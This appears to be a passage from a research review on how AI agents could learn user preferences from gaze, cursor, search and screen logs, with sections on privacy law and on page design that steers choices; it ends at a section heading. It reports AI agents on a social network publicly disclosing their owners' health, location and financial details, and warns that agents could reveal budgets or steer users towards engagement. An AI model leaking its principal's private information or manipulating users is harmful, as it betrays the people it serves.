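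*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews ways to avoid needing gaze recordings once a model is in use. One is to generate gaze data from the text, as GazeReward does, but this discards everything specific to the reader. Another is to train the model to predict reading times as a second task, so that the recordings influence what it learns but it needs only text afterwards. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about images. A model is first trained on examples of reasoning guided by where people looked, then trained further with rewards mainly for correct answers. The finished model receives only the image and the question.

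Weighting labels by confidence would also avoid the problem, because the logs affect only how much each label counts in training, and the finished reward model takes only text as input.

A personal agent can collect logs more easily, because its user reads its answers anyway. But a log of how the user read one answer can help with the next only if the agent learns something from it that applies to new text, such as that this user never reads past the second paragraph.

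## What do shopping logs, search logs and screen recordings add outside the laboratory?

Online shops and search engines have long kept records of how people choose. As they serve pages, they can log which ones a visitor opens, in what order and for how long. These records are *implicit feedback*, evidence of preference that comes from ordinary use without anyone rating anything. They are less detailed than laboratory records, since they show that someone opened a product page but not what that person read on it. However, they cover purchases that people made with their own money.

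### What browsing adds to purchases

Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela (2016), in *Zooming In on Choice*, followed people shopping online for digital cameras, who made 14 searches on average before buying. Each shopper stayed within a small part of the range on offer, and the features of the cameras they looked at early on were a good guide to those of the one they bought. But they usually came across that camera only towards the end. An agent watching the first few searches could have worked out roughly what the shopper wanted before the shopper found it.

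Browsing records can also keep a model from overestimating how strongly customers prefer the products they buy. Suppose a customer would choose their usual shampoo over a rival 60% of the time if they compared the two. Looking up the rival takes effort, so they usually don't bother, and they buy their usual brand 90% of the time. Under the logit formula, a model that assumes they compared both would put the difference in utility at log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, when it is really log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4. Morozov, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Preference Heterogeneity in Markets with Costly Search*, found this kind of error in a panel of customers' searches and purchases. A model that ignored the effort of searching overestimated how much customers differ in their liking for particular products by 53%. An agent that made the same mistake would overestimate its user's brand loyalty and overlook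 substitutes the user would have been happy with.

Logs can also help identify product characteristics that matter to buyers but are missing from the catalogue. In *Learning Product Characteristics and Consumer Preferences from Search Data*, Armona, Lewis and Zervas infer these characteristics from what people search for. If travellers who open one hotel's page often open another's, the two hotels probably share something travellers care about, even if neither listing mentions it.

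These studies describe markets, and they don't show how much browsing data would improve predictions for one customer. The laptop experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant. In it, a record of search improved predictions most when there were few choices to learn from, as is usual with cameras and hotels.

### Correcting clicks for position

Search logs partly reflect the layout of the results page, because the layout affects what people see first. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) measured this effect with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They reversed the order of Google's results for some participants, who still favoured the links near the top even though Google had ranked those lowest. The researchers concluded that clicks are informative but biased. A click is a poor measure of a result's absolute quality, but a reasonable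 guide to which of several results the person preferred. Someone who clicks the third result has probably read the first two and wanted them less.

Later systems correct for position with a simple model:

P(click) = P(the person looks at the result) × P(click, if they look)

Suppose 90% of people look at the first search result and 18% click it, while 30% look at the fifth and 9% click it. The first result gets twice as many clicks, but only 20% of those who see it click, compared with 30% for the fifth. Dividing each click by the probability that people look at that position removes the advantage of ranking higher. A search engine can estimate these probabilities without an eye tracker by randomly reordering results for a small share of visitors. If the same result gets 18% of clicks in the first position and 6% in the fifth, people are three times as likely to look at the first position.

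The correction works for averages over many people. For one traveller who ignored the fifth flight in a list, it gives only a 30% chance that they saw it. To learn more, an agent needs a record of that traveller's attention, and on most computers the easiest one to collect is a record of cursor movements.

### How well the cursor stands in for the eye

Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results Pages*, recorded the cursor and gaze of 47 people in a laboratory. For each of 2,776 Google pages, participants imagined wanting to buy a given product and clicked the result they would choose. The cursor was on average 373 pixels from the point of gaze, which is nearly ten centimetres on the 17-inch screen they used and well over twice the error of a good webcam tracker. An earlier study found an average distance of only 178 pixels,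 so the match between cursor and gaze varies a lot between settings.

Cursor movements can still help predict where people look. Latifzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from cursor movements whether an ad had received more than the median share of looking time. The best reported F1 scores were 93% for text ads that resemble ordinary results and 73% for display ads with pictures and prices. F1 combines the share of the network's positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. The network needed only the first five to ten seconds of movement.

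Some of this accuracy may come from the page layout rather than the cursor data. The network also received the position and size of each ad, and people look more at things near the top however they move the cursor. All the models in the comparison had the cursor data, so the results don't show how well position alone would have done.

*AdSight* (Villaizán-Vallelado, Salvatori and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings to predict how many seconds a person spent looking at each ad. Its model was off by 1.69 seconds, compared with 2.23 for a simpler network that did not learn from the type and position of each ad. People spent about 22 seconds on a page, and some pages had many ads, so an error of 1.69 seconds may be large relative to the time spent on any one ad. The model's average F1 score was 76% when it predicted only whether a person had noticed a type of ad, ranging from 67% for text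 ads at the top of the page to 83% for those at the bottom.

An agent could use such predictions as a rough check on whether its user saw an option, but not to tell which of two neighbouring prices the user read. Noticing an option is also weak evidence of wanting it. Display ads drew more looks than Latifzadeh and colleagues had expected, but they received the final click in only about 12% of trials.

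### Time spent and time well spent

Search engines also use dwell time, as do recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees next. In search, it helps separate useful clicks from disappointing ones. Someone who returns to the results after three seconds probably did not find what they wanted, and a common rule counts a click as satisfying only if the visitor stays for at least 30 seconds. The rule makes sense when people arrive with a question, but it makes less sense when they scroll through a feed with no particular aim, because they can spend a long time on things they would rather have skipped.

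*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment in which American smartphone users were given a tool to limit their own future screen time. They used it and cut their use substantially. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A system that infers preferences from time spent would count that use as evidence that people want more of it.

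Ranking posts by engagement has a similar flaw. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for people with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, but people did not prefer the political posts it picked. Optimising for clicks, dwell time or likes is still standard practice in recommender systems (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavior Latticing*).

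This is the inversion problem on a larger scale, and better tracking would not solve it. Limits that people set on their own behaviour are more informative, because people choose them at calmer moments.

### Assistants that watch the screen

An assistant that sees the whole screen could notice such limits, along with what else a person does across shops, email and documents. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) recounts how early systems of this kind matched a user's actions against a fixed library of goals. They could therefore recognise only goals a designer had thought of, whereas language models can describe a goal in words.

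*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns screenshots into short statements about the user. A vision model first describes what is on the screen and what the user is doing. A language model then explains what this might mean, writes a statement, and rates its confidence in the statement and how quickly it will go out of date. When a new statement resembles an old one, the model uses the evidence for both to rewrite them. In one example, the system first inferred with moderate confidence that the lead developer looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After he sent some to a colleague during a meeting, it concluded with full confidence that ice cream recipes regularly distract him.

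That statement is true, but an assistant could act on it by either finding more recipes or blocking them. The system was more useful to a participant who watched video game streams. It inferred which game character interested him from where he paused, for how long, and which parts he replayed, then recommended other streamers who played that character. He watched some of them. His pauses and replays are process data in the strict sense, collected during ordinary computer use and applied to a choice he had not yet made.

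Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run the system on their last 200 emails and judge a sample of its statements, 76% of which they rated as true. In a second test, five people let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days, and rated 79% of the statements as true. But versions without some of the system's main parts were about as accurate on the emails. Many of the statements were also plain facts, such as where a participant worked, which require little inference and reveal no preference.

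An agent also needs to know which statements to trust. Participants confirmed every statement that had the highest confidence. For all statements together, Shaikh and colleagues report a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better. On the emails, the full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that could not search its older statements. Giving every email statement a confidence of 0.76, the share that were true, would have scored 0.18. On the screen recordings the system scored 0.28, while a constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored 0.17. The system's confidence therefore did little to separate true statements from false ones, although its errors were mostly in giving true statements too little confidence, which is safer than giving false ones too much.

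Some of the mistakes came from material that users received. In one case, the system read a phishing email and attributed the interests in it to the recipient. Other people partly determine what appears on a user's screen, just as a search engine partly determines what people see first on a results page.

### From what people do to why they do it

Zhao and colleagues' system starts from screenshots, as Shaikh and colleagues' does, and tries to infer motives. It groups the day's observations, including ones that seem unrelated or in tension, and uses a language model to suggest a motive that might explain each group. It then repeats the step on those explanations to find patterns that last across days. One participant checked his Instagram likes, programming contest rankings and other people's salaries, and from these the system inferred that he often judges himself by external measures.

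Nine participants rated statements from both systems on a scale from −3 to 3. Statements about motives scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy narrowly missed significance, but with only nine raters, statements about motives may still be less accurate. In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. They thought actions based on inferred motives addressed their underlying needs better than actions based on the task alone (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), but found both equally useful in the moment.

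Some of the motives the system inferred were wrong in ways a log could not reveal. It treated one participant's evenings cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from research, and he disagreed. It had data on another participant only from spring break, and she did not recognise herself in its description.

Agreement is also a lenient test, because people tend to see a general description as an accurate portrait of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. One participant in the email study wrote, "People should use this instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs," but people readily accept horoscopes too. Neither team ran the stricter test of mixing in statements inferred from someone else's screen and checking whether people reject them.

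Predicting behaviour is a harder test. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a model trained on a month of phone screens from 20 people, covering more than 360,000 actions. Of its predictions, 17.1% were a good match for what the user did next, as scored by a language model. That is respectable given how many things a person can do with a phone, but an agent that acted on every prediction would usually be wrong.

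Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, included the kind of control that the rating studies lack. They had language models read logs of web searches, programming questions and film ratings, and label each action with a likely state of mind, such as following a promising lead or giving up. They then tested whether the labels helped to predict behaviour, such as whether the session would continue. As a control, they shuffled the labels within each session. The table gives the average change in F1 over four tasks, in relative terms:

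| Records | Labels compared with behaviour alone | Labels compared with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | +7.7% | +0.4% |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | +0.5% | −0.4% |
| Web searches (AOL) | +0.8% | −0.1% |

Almost all of the gain remains when the labels are shuffled onto the wrong actions. Zerhoudi and Granitzer suggest that adding any extra input to the network may help it learn. The gain may also remain because shuffling preserves how many labels of each kind a session contains, so the network can still tell a successful session from a frustrating one. In the film data, the models could label a high rating as success and a low one as a poor lead, so the labels may mostly repeat the star rating. Either way, there is little sign that guessing someone's state of mind at each step adds much to a log that already includes clicks.

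### What people thought and did not say

None of these studies recorded what people were thinking. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) did, by having 1,058 people chat with AI models about their own tasks and privately note why they sent a message or how they felt about an answer. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to guess these thoughts from the conversation. Another language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the person's note. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The models did poorly on reactions even though they could usually see the person's next message.

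People often kept their complaints to themselves. Their private notes showed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while their messages in the same conversations showed 450. An assistant that took silence for approval would have missed more than half of the cases in the notes. The three models also predicted people's next messages better when they had the notes, and the average similarity score rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100.

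Jin and colleagues also trained a small model on answers rewritten to address people's complaints. On a standard test, it won 48.1% of comparisons when the rewrites drew on private thoughts and 43.6% when they drew on messages. The thoughts supplied more than twice as many complaints, so the higher win rate may come partly from having more examples. Asking people to write down their thoughts may also have made those thoughts clearer.

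The private notes show how much a transcript leaves out, but not how much of that a log could recover. *ThoughtTrace* records the time of each message but has no cursor or gaze data. A user who scrolls past half of an answer may well be unhappy with it. Pairing reading logs with private notes would show how often such users are unhappy.

An assistant can also ask users what they want instead of guessing. *InterQuest* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a shopping and travel assistant that infers lasting interests, such as caring about hygiene in restaurants, and asks about the least certain ones. It multiplies its confidence that an interest is real by its confidence about where the interest applies. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.48, which is close to maximum uncertainty, so a question is worthwhile. Asking would help less if the product were 0.95, because the answer would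 probably change nothing, or 0.05, because the assistant would not use the inference anyway.

In a test with 18 people, 87.5% of the resulting statements were right, compared with 57.6% when a fixed rule chose the questions. Participants spent about a tenth of their time answering questions. With the fixed rule, 46 of the 61 errors were about scope, such as assuming that someone who cares about shopping stops on overseas tours cares about them on every tour. Screen recordings can also leave scope unclear. A traveller's log may show that they checked layovers on three business trips, but not whether they would mind a long one on holiday. *InterQuest* does not log hovering or gaze, so it is unknown whether such a log would reduce the number of questions it needs to ask.

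An assistant can also learn from how people react to its offers. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches the desktop and decides when to offer help. Coco counts engaging with an offer as approval and dismissing it as disapproval. It also counts past moments when the user got stuck or repeated the same operation as missed opportunities to help. In a week with ten people, Coco's F1 score for judging when help was welcome rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Someone who repeats an operation may be practising it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the missed opportunities are possible openings, not confirmed preferences.

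Coco needs this second source because learning only from dismissals could lead it to make fewer offers, which would leave it with fewer reactions to learn from.

### When the agent does the searching

Delegation makes this problem worse. The traveller's log exists because they searched for flights themselves. If an agent searches for them next time and presents one flight, there are no opened cells, comparisons or rejected options to record. As the agent gets better at its job, the user does less that it can learn from. It would have to rely on whatever the traveller does while supervising it and on older logs, which become a less accurate guide to what the traveller wants as their life changes.

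Balaskas, Komis and colleagues (2026), in *When Interfaces "Act for You"*, examined what is left to observe when an assistant acts for the shopper. They tracked the eyes of 72 people doing three set shopping tasks through a chat window. Sometimes the assistant only made recommendations. At other times it added items to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and people could undo or edit these actions. Half of the participants saw minimal messages, and the other half saw a preview of each action with the reasons for it.

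People finished faster when the assistant acted for them, but they trusted it less, felt less in control and were more likely to override it. Previews softened the loss of trust and control but did not reliably reduce overrides. They also drew people's eyes to the information the assistant supplied, and people started checking its actions sooner.

People who supervise an agent leave a record of what they check, how soon they check it and what they change. An override resembles a shopper swapping one item for another, because the person has seen the agent's choice and wanted something else. It may also express a wish for control, since people felt uneasy when the assistant acted. Balaskas and colleagues set the tasks, so their results show that people check and override, but not whether an agent could learn someone's tastes from this.

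Acceptance is harder to interpret, and here a record of looking could be valuable. Suppose an agent books a flight with a five-hour layover and gives a 50% chance that the traveller cares about layovers. Half of all travellers check the layover, whether or not they care about it. Of those who check, 80% of the ones who care change the booking, and so do 5% of the ones who don't. Bayes' rule then gives:

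| What the agent observes | Probability that the traveller cares about layovers |
|---|---|
| They check the layover and change the booking | 0.94 |
| They check it and accept the booking | 0.17 |
| They accept without checking | 0.50 |
| They accept, and the agent doesn't know whether they checked | 0.38 |

An agent that records only which flights its user accepts would gradually conclude that the user doesn't mind long layovers, even if the user had never looked at the layover times. Logging what the user checks before accepting would prevent this. The log would still lack the comparisons the user made before delegating the search, because someone who sees a single flight reveals nothing about the ones the agent left out. The agent could sometimes show three flights and let the user choose, but this would use up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

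## What else do these records give away, and what protects people?

The log that could help an agent choose a traveller's next flight also contains information that the traveller never chose to reveal and that a seller would like to have. The booking shows only that the traveller paid $310 for flight A, while the log shows that they looked at flight B's price of $480 for half a second and never returned to B. This suggests that $480 was more than they could or would pay.

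Suppose the table had a fourth column, for wheelchair assistance at the gate. The traveller opens that cell for every flight, then books the cheapest acceptable one. The booking is ordinary, but the log suggests that the traveller or a companion has trouble walking. That inference could be wrong, because opening a cell takes almost no effort and people look at many things out of curiosity.

People also have less control over where they look than over what they buy. Someone who wants to keep an illness private can avoid buying a book about it, but may not be able to stop their eyes from jumping to the title.

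### What researchers have inferred from eyes

Researchers have told people apart by how fast their eyes move and how their pupils react. One method needs only an ordinary smartphone camera to film the eyes as they follow a moving target. Studies have found unusual eye movements in people with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, autism and depression. Alcohol makes the eyes' jumps slower and less accurate, and people addicted to alcohol, cocaine or tobacco tend to look more at pictures related to that drug.

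Gaze can also reveal skills. Native and non-native English speakers move their eyes differently when reading English, and eye tracking can identify the words a reader finds hard. Experts in chess, mathematics and several branches of medicine look at a scene differently from novices. Age affects how widely people explore a picture. Researchers have also used gaze and pupil size to study phobias and sexual interests, which people may never have told anyone about. In a recent experiment with 100 people and 1,000 stimuli, a model learned to predict from a person's gaze how private they felt the material was.

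Most of these results come from laboratories, and many are differences between two groups' averages. Applying them to everyone who uses a product is much harder. Suppose 2% of users have some illness, and a program correctly classifies 90% of people with it and 90% of people without it. Among 1,000 users, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so about 84% of the people it flags don't have the illness. Identifying someone also gets harder as the number of people to compare them with grows. A program that wrongly matches one stranger in a hundred could tell apart the members of a household fairly well, but in a database of a million people it would return about 10,000 false matches.

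The quality of the recording matters as much as the number of people. A jump of the eyes lasts about 30 to 80 milliseconds. The website that Chang and colleagues used to study chatbot users logged gaze about ten times a second, so it would miss most of a jump, and with it the speed that some identity and health tests rely on. The richer records below are the more revealing ones:

| Record | What it could reveal besides preferences |
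|---|---|
| Cells or pages opened | Budget, plans, health needs |
| Cursor movements and keystrokes | Hesitation, and passwords or messages if the log keeps the typed text |
| Gaze position | Reading difficulty, expertise, interests |
| Fast gaze data with pupil size | Identity, intoxication, signs of some illnesses |
| Video of the eyes | Identity from the iris, and approximate age |

An agent needs only the data in the first row to tell whether its user checked the layover. A webcam tracker has to process the data in the last row to get the data in the third, so much of the user's privacy depends on whether the tracker deletes the video afterwards.

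### Who already collects such records

Many websites run session-replay scripts, which log visitors' cursor movements, scrolling and clicks so designers can play back a visit and see where people got stuck. Eye-tracking glasses record more, because they need an outward-facing camera to work out what the wearer is looking at. Steil, Koelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *PrivacEye* that this camera threatens the privacy of bystanders as well as the wearer.

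AI companies have their own reason to collect process data. Models learn mostly from finished work, such as published text and code, which rarely shows how the person produced it. Oderinwale argues in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that companies hoping to automate expert work will therefore want records of that work from the software experts use to do it.

In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to train AI models to use computers (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Employees could not opt out. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents, credit card details and, according to RTÉ, health information. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition to scrap the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn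 employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

On 22 June Meta suspended the whole programme because sensitive data, including private conversations and performance data, had been open to everyone at the company. Two months later the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings. The tool had stored what was on people's screens, so the leak exposed private information without anyone having to infer traits from cursor paths.

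A second case involves the people who produce preference labels. Outlier, owned by the American company Scale AI, pays more than 900,000 freelancers for tasks such as writing prompts and ranking AI answers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging that advertising and analytics tools track the freelancers as they work, that they must undergo repeated face checks, and that the company ignores requests for their data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, mentions up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group working with noyb, found that it could turn a file of this tracking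 data into a video of a whole work session.

Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says contributors know about its practices and consent to them. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo (2026) reported on them in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. If the allegations are right, there is already a record of how annotators compare answers that is much like the one de Langis and colleagues collected from study volunteers, but far larger. Nothing in the complaints suggests that anyone uses this record to improve the labels.

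Records can also reach outside companies, even though an employee who accepts that their manager can see a log has not agreed to show it to an advertiser. Researchers at three American universities examined common employee-monitoring programs and found 121 instances of nine platforms sending workers' data to outside companies, including Meta (Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026)). The data included names and email addresses, and Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that the platforms did not clearly disclose the practice.

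### Agents that reveal facts about their owners

A personal agent adds another way for a record to leak, because it can repeat its contents to others. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. Many of these agents also do everyday work for their owners and may have access to their owners' files. Each agent in the study was publicly linked to its owner's Twitter account, so the researchers could compare 10,659 agent-owner pairs.

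The agents resembled their owners slightly but consistently. Owners who wrote more about cryptocurrency, or used more capital letters, tended to have agents that did the same. Of 43 such features, 37 were significantly linked between owner and agent, though the strongest correlation was only 0.17. The resemblance remained among agents whose owners hadn't written a public description for them, so Luo and colleagues think agents pick it up mostly from everyday use.

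Claude Haiku then checked the agents' 44,588 posts for personal information about the owners and found that 34.6% of the agents had posted some within a week of the platform's launch. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, about three-quarters of the revealing posts mentioned the owner's work, 27% a location, 12% financial details and 2.4% health information. One agent disclosed its owner's haemophilia and another its owner's exact morning routine.

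People who checked a sample found that 12% of these detections were false alarms. But the count left out 3,381 posts that Claude was less sure about, and the same check suggests that more than half of those were real disclosures. A harder problem is that a language model can invent details about its owner. The test measured whether a post appeared to reveal something, so some of the details may be made up.

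Agents that resembled their owners more also disclosed more, but the link is weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in resemblance went with a 1.3-percentage-point rise in the probability of a disclosure. A simple explanation for both is that some agents had seen more of their owners' lives. As far as the study shows, none of the agents had logs of gaze or cursor movements. Luo and colleagues warn that an agent negotiating with a seller could reveal its owner's financial limits in the same way. A log showing that the traveller dropped every flight above $400 would give the agent a precise figure to reveal.

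Luo and colleagues suggest splitting an agent's memory so the agent can use private information to complete a task but not in anything it publishes. Keeping the information private would be harder when the task is a negotiation, because an agent that rejects every offer above $400 reveals the limit without mentioning it.

### What technical protection costs

The simplest protection is to keep the log on the user's device. An agent that runs there can use every detail without sending any of it to a company. It loses accuracy only because its model has to be small enough to run on the device. If the agent relies on a larger model on a company's servers, the device could send a summary, such as "has rejected long layovers on three trips". The summary is still personal, but it won't contain passwords or mention wheelchairs unless the program includes them.

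A device can also release only the final selection. Apple's Vision Pro headset tracks the wearer's eyes so they can point by looking, but it shares only what they select with apps. This protects people well against apps, but it also withholds any information about preferences that process data could add to the choice itself.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a report can reveal, which programs usually meet by adding random noise. For a report on whether the traveller opened the layover cell, the limit is

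P(report, if they opened it) ≤ e^ε × P(report, if they did not)

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection. The program can meet the limit by reporting the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise.

The cost shows up in the earlier example, in which 90% of travellers who care about layovers open the cell, 30% of the others do, and the agent starts at 0.5. This is what it can conclude from a report that the cell was open:

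| ε | Reports that are true | Probability that the traveller cares |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.57 |

At ε = 1, the report loses about half its usefulness to the agent. A company studying its customers loses much less, because the errors average out across many reports. From 10,000 reports, it could still estimate the share of travellers who open the cell to within about two percentage points.

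Averaging also undoes the protection for an individual. If the traveller opens the layover cell on every trip, about seven in ten noisy reports will be true, and after enough trips anyone holding the reports can see the pattern. The ε values add up, so ten reports at 1 could amount to a single report at 10, which gives hardly any protection. But a personal agent is useful because it learns one person's habits over many choices. Oderinwale makes a related point that anonymity relies on hiding a person in a crowd, so it works less well as agents take on specialised tasks that few people share.

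Designers could use the model that predicted how private people found a stimulus to add more noise to gaze data from sensitive moments and less to the rest, but the model needs the unprotected gaze data to make that prediction. For eye-tracking glasses, Steil and colleagues used a shutter that covers the outward-facing camera when software classifies the situation as private. According to Ulm University's interview with a researcher on eye data, no single method can guarantee complete privacy in every use of eye tracking.

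### What the law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information that can be linked to a person, including logs of gaze and cursor movements. A company needs a legal basis for collecting this data and may not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that Meta had exempted its European staff from the tool, but internal documents showed that it still captured their emails and chats with American colleagues. The privacy group noyb argues that using these messages to train an AI model breaks the rule on reuse, because people did not supply them for that purpose. Meta described the capture as accidental overflow, and the Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation at the time of the report.

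The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and to biometric data when someone uses them to identify a person. A gaze log that an agent uses only to learn about layovers doesn't qualify for the biometric protection. It may still count as health data, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the extra protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. The traveller who kept opening the wheelchair cells might have a stronger claim to that protection than one who only compared prices.

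Platform workers such as Outlier's have further rights. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights and the limits of the GDPR* notes that this leaves ordinary employees with weaker rights, although employers of all kinds now use software to manage people. Enforcement is also weak. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung counts fewer than five data protection complaints per 100,000 workers in Bavaria in 2024, and regulators outside Italy rarely investigate workplaces on their own initiative.

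American state laws are narrower. Illinois requires consent before a company collects a scan of someone's iris or face geometry. That could apply to a webcam tracker that maps the face, but not to the gaze coordinates it produces. California's general privacy law covers a person's interactions with a website, which would include cursor logs. In 2024 the state added neural data to its list of sensitive information, but the definition covers only measurements of nervous system activity and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. An eye tracker films the eye, so gaze probably falls outside the definition even when a company uses it to guess what someone is thinking. Colorado's 2024 law protects neural data only if it is used to identify someone.

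UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, took a broader view in its 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which also covers non-neural data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. That provision comes closest to describing what a preference-reading agent does, but the recommendation does not bind any government.

### How people behave when they know about the record

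Consent requires telling people about the log, and people who know about it may search differently. The researchers Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google search volumes before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how closely the US government monitored the internet. Searches fell for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. The data cover whole countries, so they don't show who stopped searching, but if someone stops looking up an illness, their search record won't show that they wanted to know about it.

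People also change their behaviour to influence what a system learns. In 2024, Sarah Cen and colleagues built a music player and had participants use it. Those who were told that it chose songs mainly from likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted to algorithms in ordinary life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on interviews and Reddit posts, describes workers who use technical tricks to defeat the software that monitors them.

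A modest change of this kind can ruin the signal. Suppose half of the travellers who care about wheelchair assistance, and would normally open the cell, leave it shut because they know about the log. With the same starting numbers as for layovers, the share of them who open it falls from 90% to 45%, while 30% of the others still do:

| What the agent observes | Probability that they care, if nobody knows about the log | Probability that they care, if half avoid the cell |
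|---|---|---|
| Traveller opens the cell | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Traveller leaves it shut | 0.125 | 0.44 |

An agent still using the old numbers would do worse than one with no log. If a traveller left the cell closed, the agent would conclude that they almost certainly don't need a wheelchair and book a flight on that basis. The travellers who avoid opening the cell also have the most reason to want the right flight.

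A pause button, like the one Meta offered its staff, would let people look up sensitive things without being recorded. The agent would have to treat the paused minutes as missing data, because a cell the traveller opened during the pause would otherwise look like one they had chosen to ignore. It should also avoid guessing why they paused.

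## Could the records be used to steer the choice they were meant to reveal?

A seller who has the traveller's log could use it to change what the traveller books. If the log shows how the traveller searches, the seller could rearrange the page to change what they look at. If it shows them hesitating, the seller could respond with a pop-up or a discount. An AI agent could also steer people without anyone planning it, if its developers reward it for a signal, such as a long look, that its own answers can produce.

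### Making some comparisons slower

A page can change how people search by making some facts slower to reach. Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, tested whether this also changes what people choose. In their first experiment, 193 people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $42.40 today or $48.80 in four weeks. The amounts and dates were hidden in MouselabWEB cells. About half the participants mostly compared amount with amount and date with date, while the rest mostly read one option and then the other. The first group was about 60% more likely to choose the larger, later sum.

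That link could exist because patient people happen to search differently. So Reeck and her co-authors gave 207 new people a page on which some cells opened a second late. One group faced the delay when moving within an option, and the other when moving between options. People took the quicker route almost every time, with an average search index of −0.85 in the first group and 0.87 in the second. The first group was also more patient. According to a model fitted to the choices, they would have needed $820 today to give up $1,000 in a month, compared with $725 for the second group.

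The effect on single choices was moderate. The regression implies that when a choice would split the second group evenly, the first group would choose the later sum about 61% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 70%. When the researchers made participants guess how the page had been manipulated, only 6 of the 207 got it right.

A seller could not assume that this trick would work on another page. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* (2018) had people choose between pairs of delayed payments instead of single ones, and found the opposite link between search style and patience.

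Choices about risk are just as unpredictable. In *Do Losses Matter?*, Mittone and Papi (2023) asked 181 people to choose between a safe and a risky lottery with the same average payout. A safe lottery might offer an 80% chance of winning 7.60 points and a 20% chance of losing 0.40, and a risky one a 20% chance of winning 35 points and an 80% chance of losing 1.25. One group could open one lottery at a time. A second saw the two possible gains side by side, then the two possible losses. A third saw everything at once. The second group chose the risky lottery 22% of the time, compared with 31% in each of the other groups.

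Mittone and Papi had predicted the reverse. They then repeated the experiment with 129 people, adding two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose. This time the group that compared gains chose the risky lottery more often (37%) than people who saw everything (34%) or people who opened one lottery at a time (28%). The first difference was not significant, and the second narrowly missed significance. Mittone and Papi suggest that a lender could use such a display to sell riskier mortgages, but they have not tested this outside the laboratory. Going by their results, a lender who misjudged whether customers were thinking about losses would push them towards the safer loan.

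### Asking for an answer at the right moment

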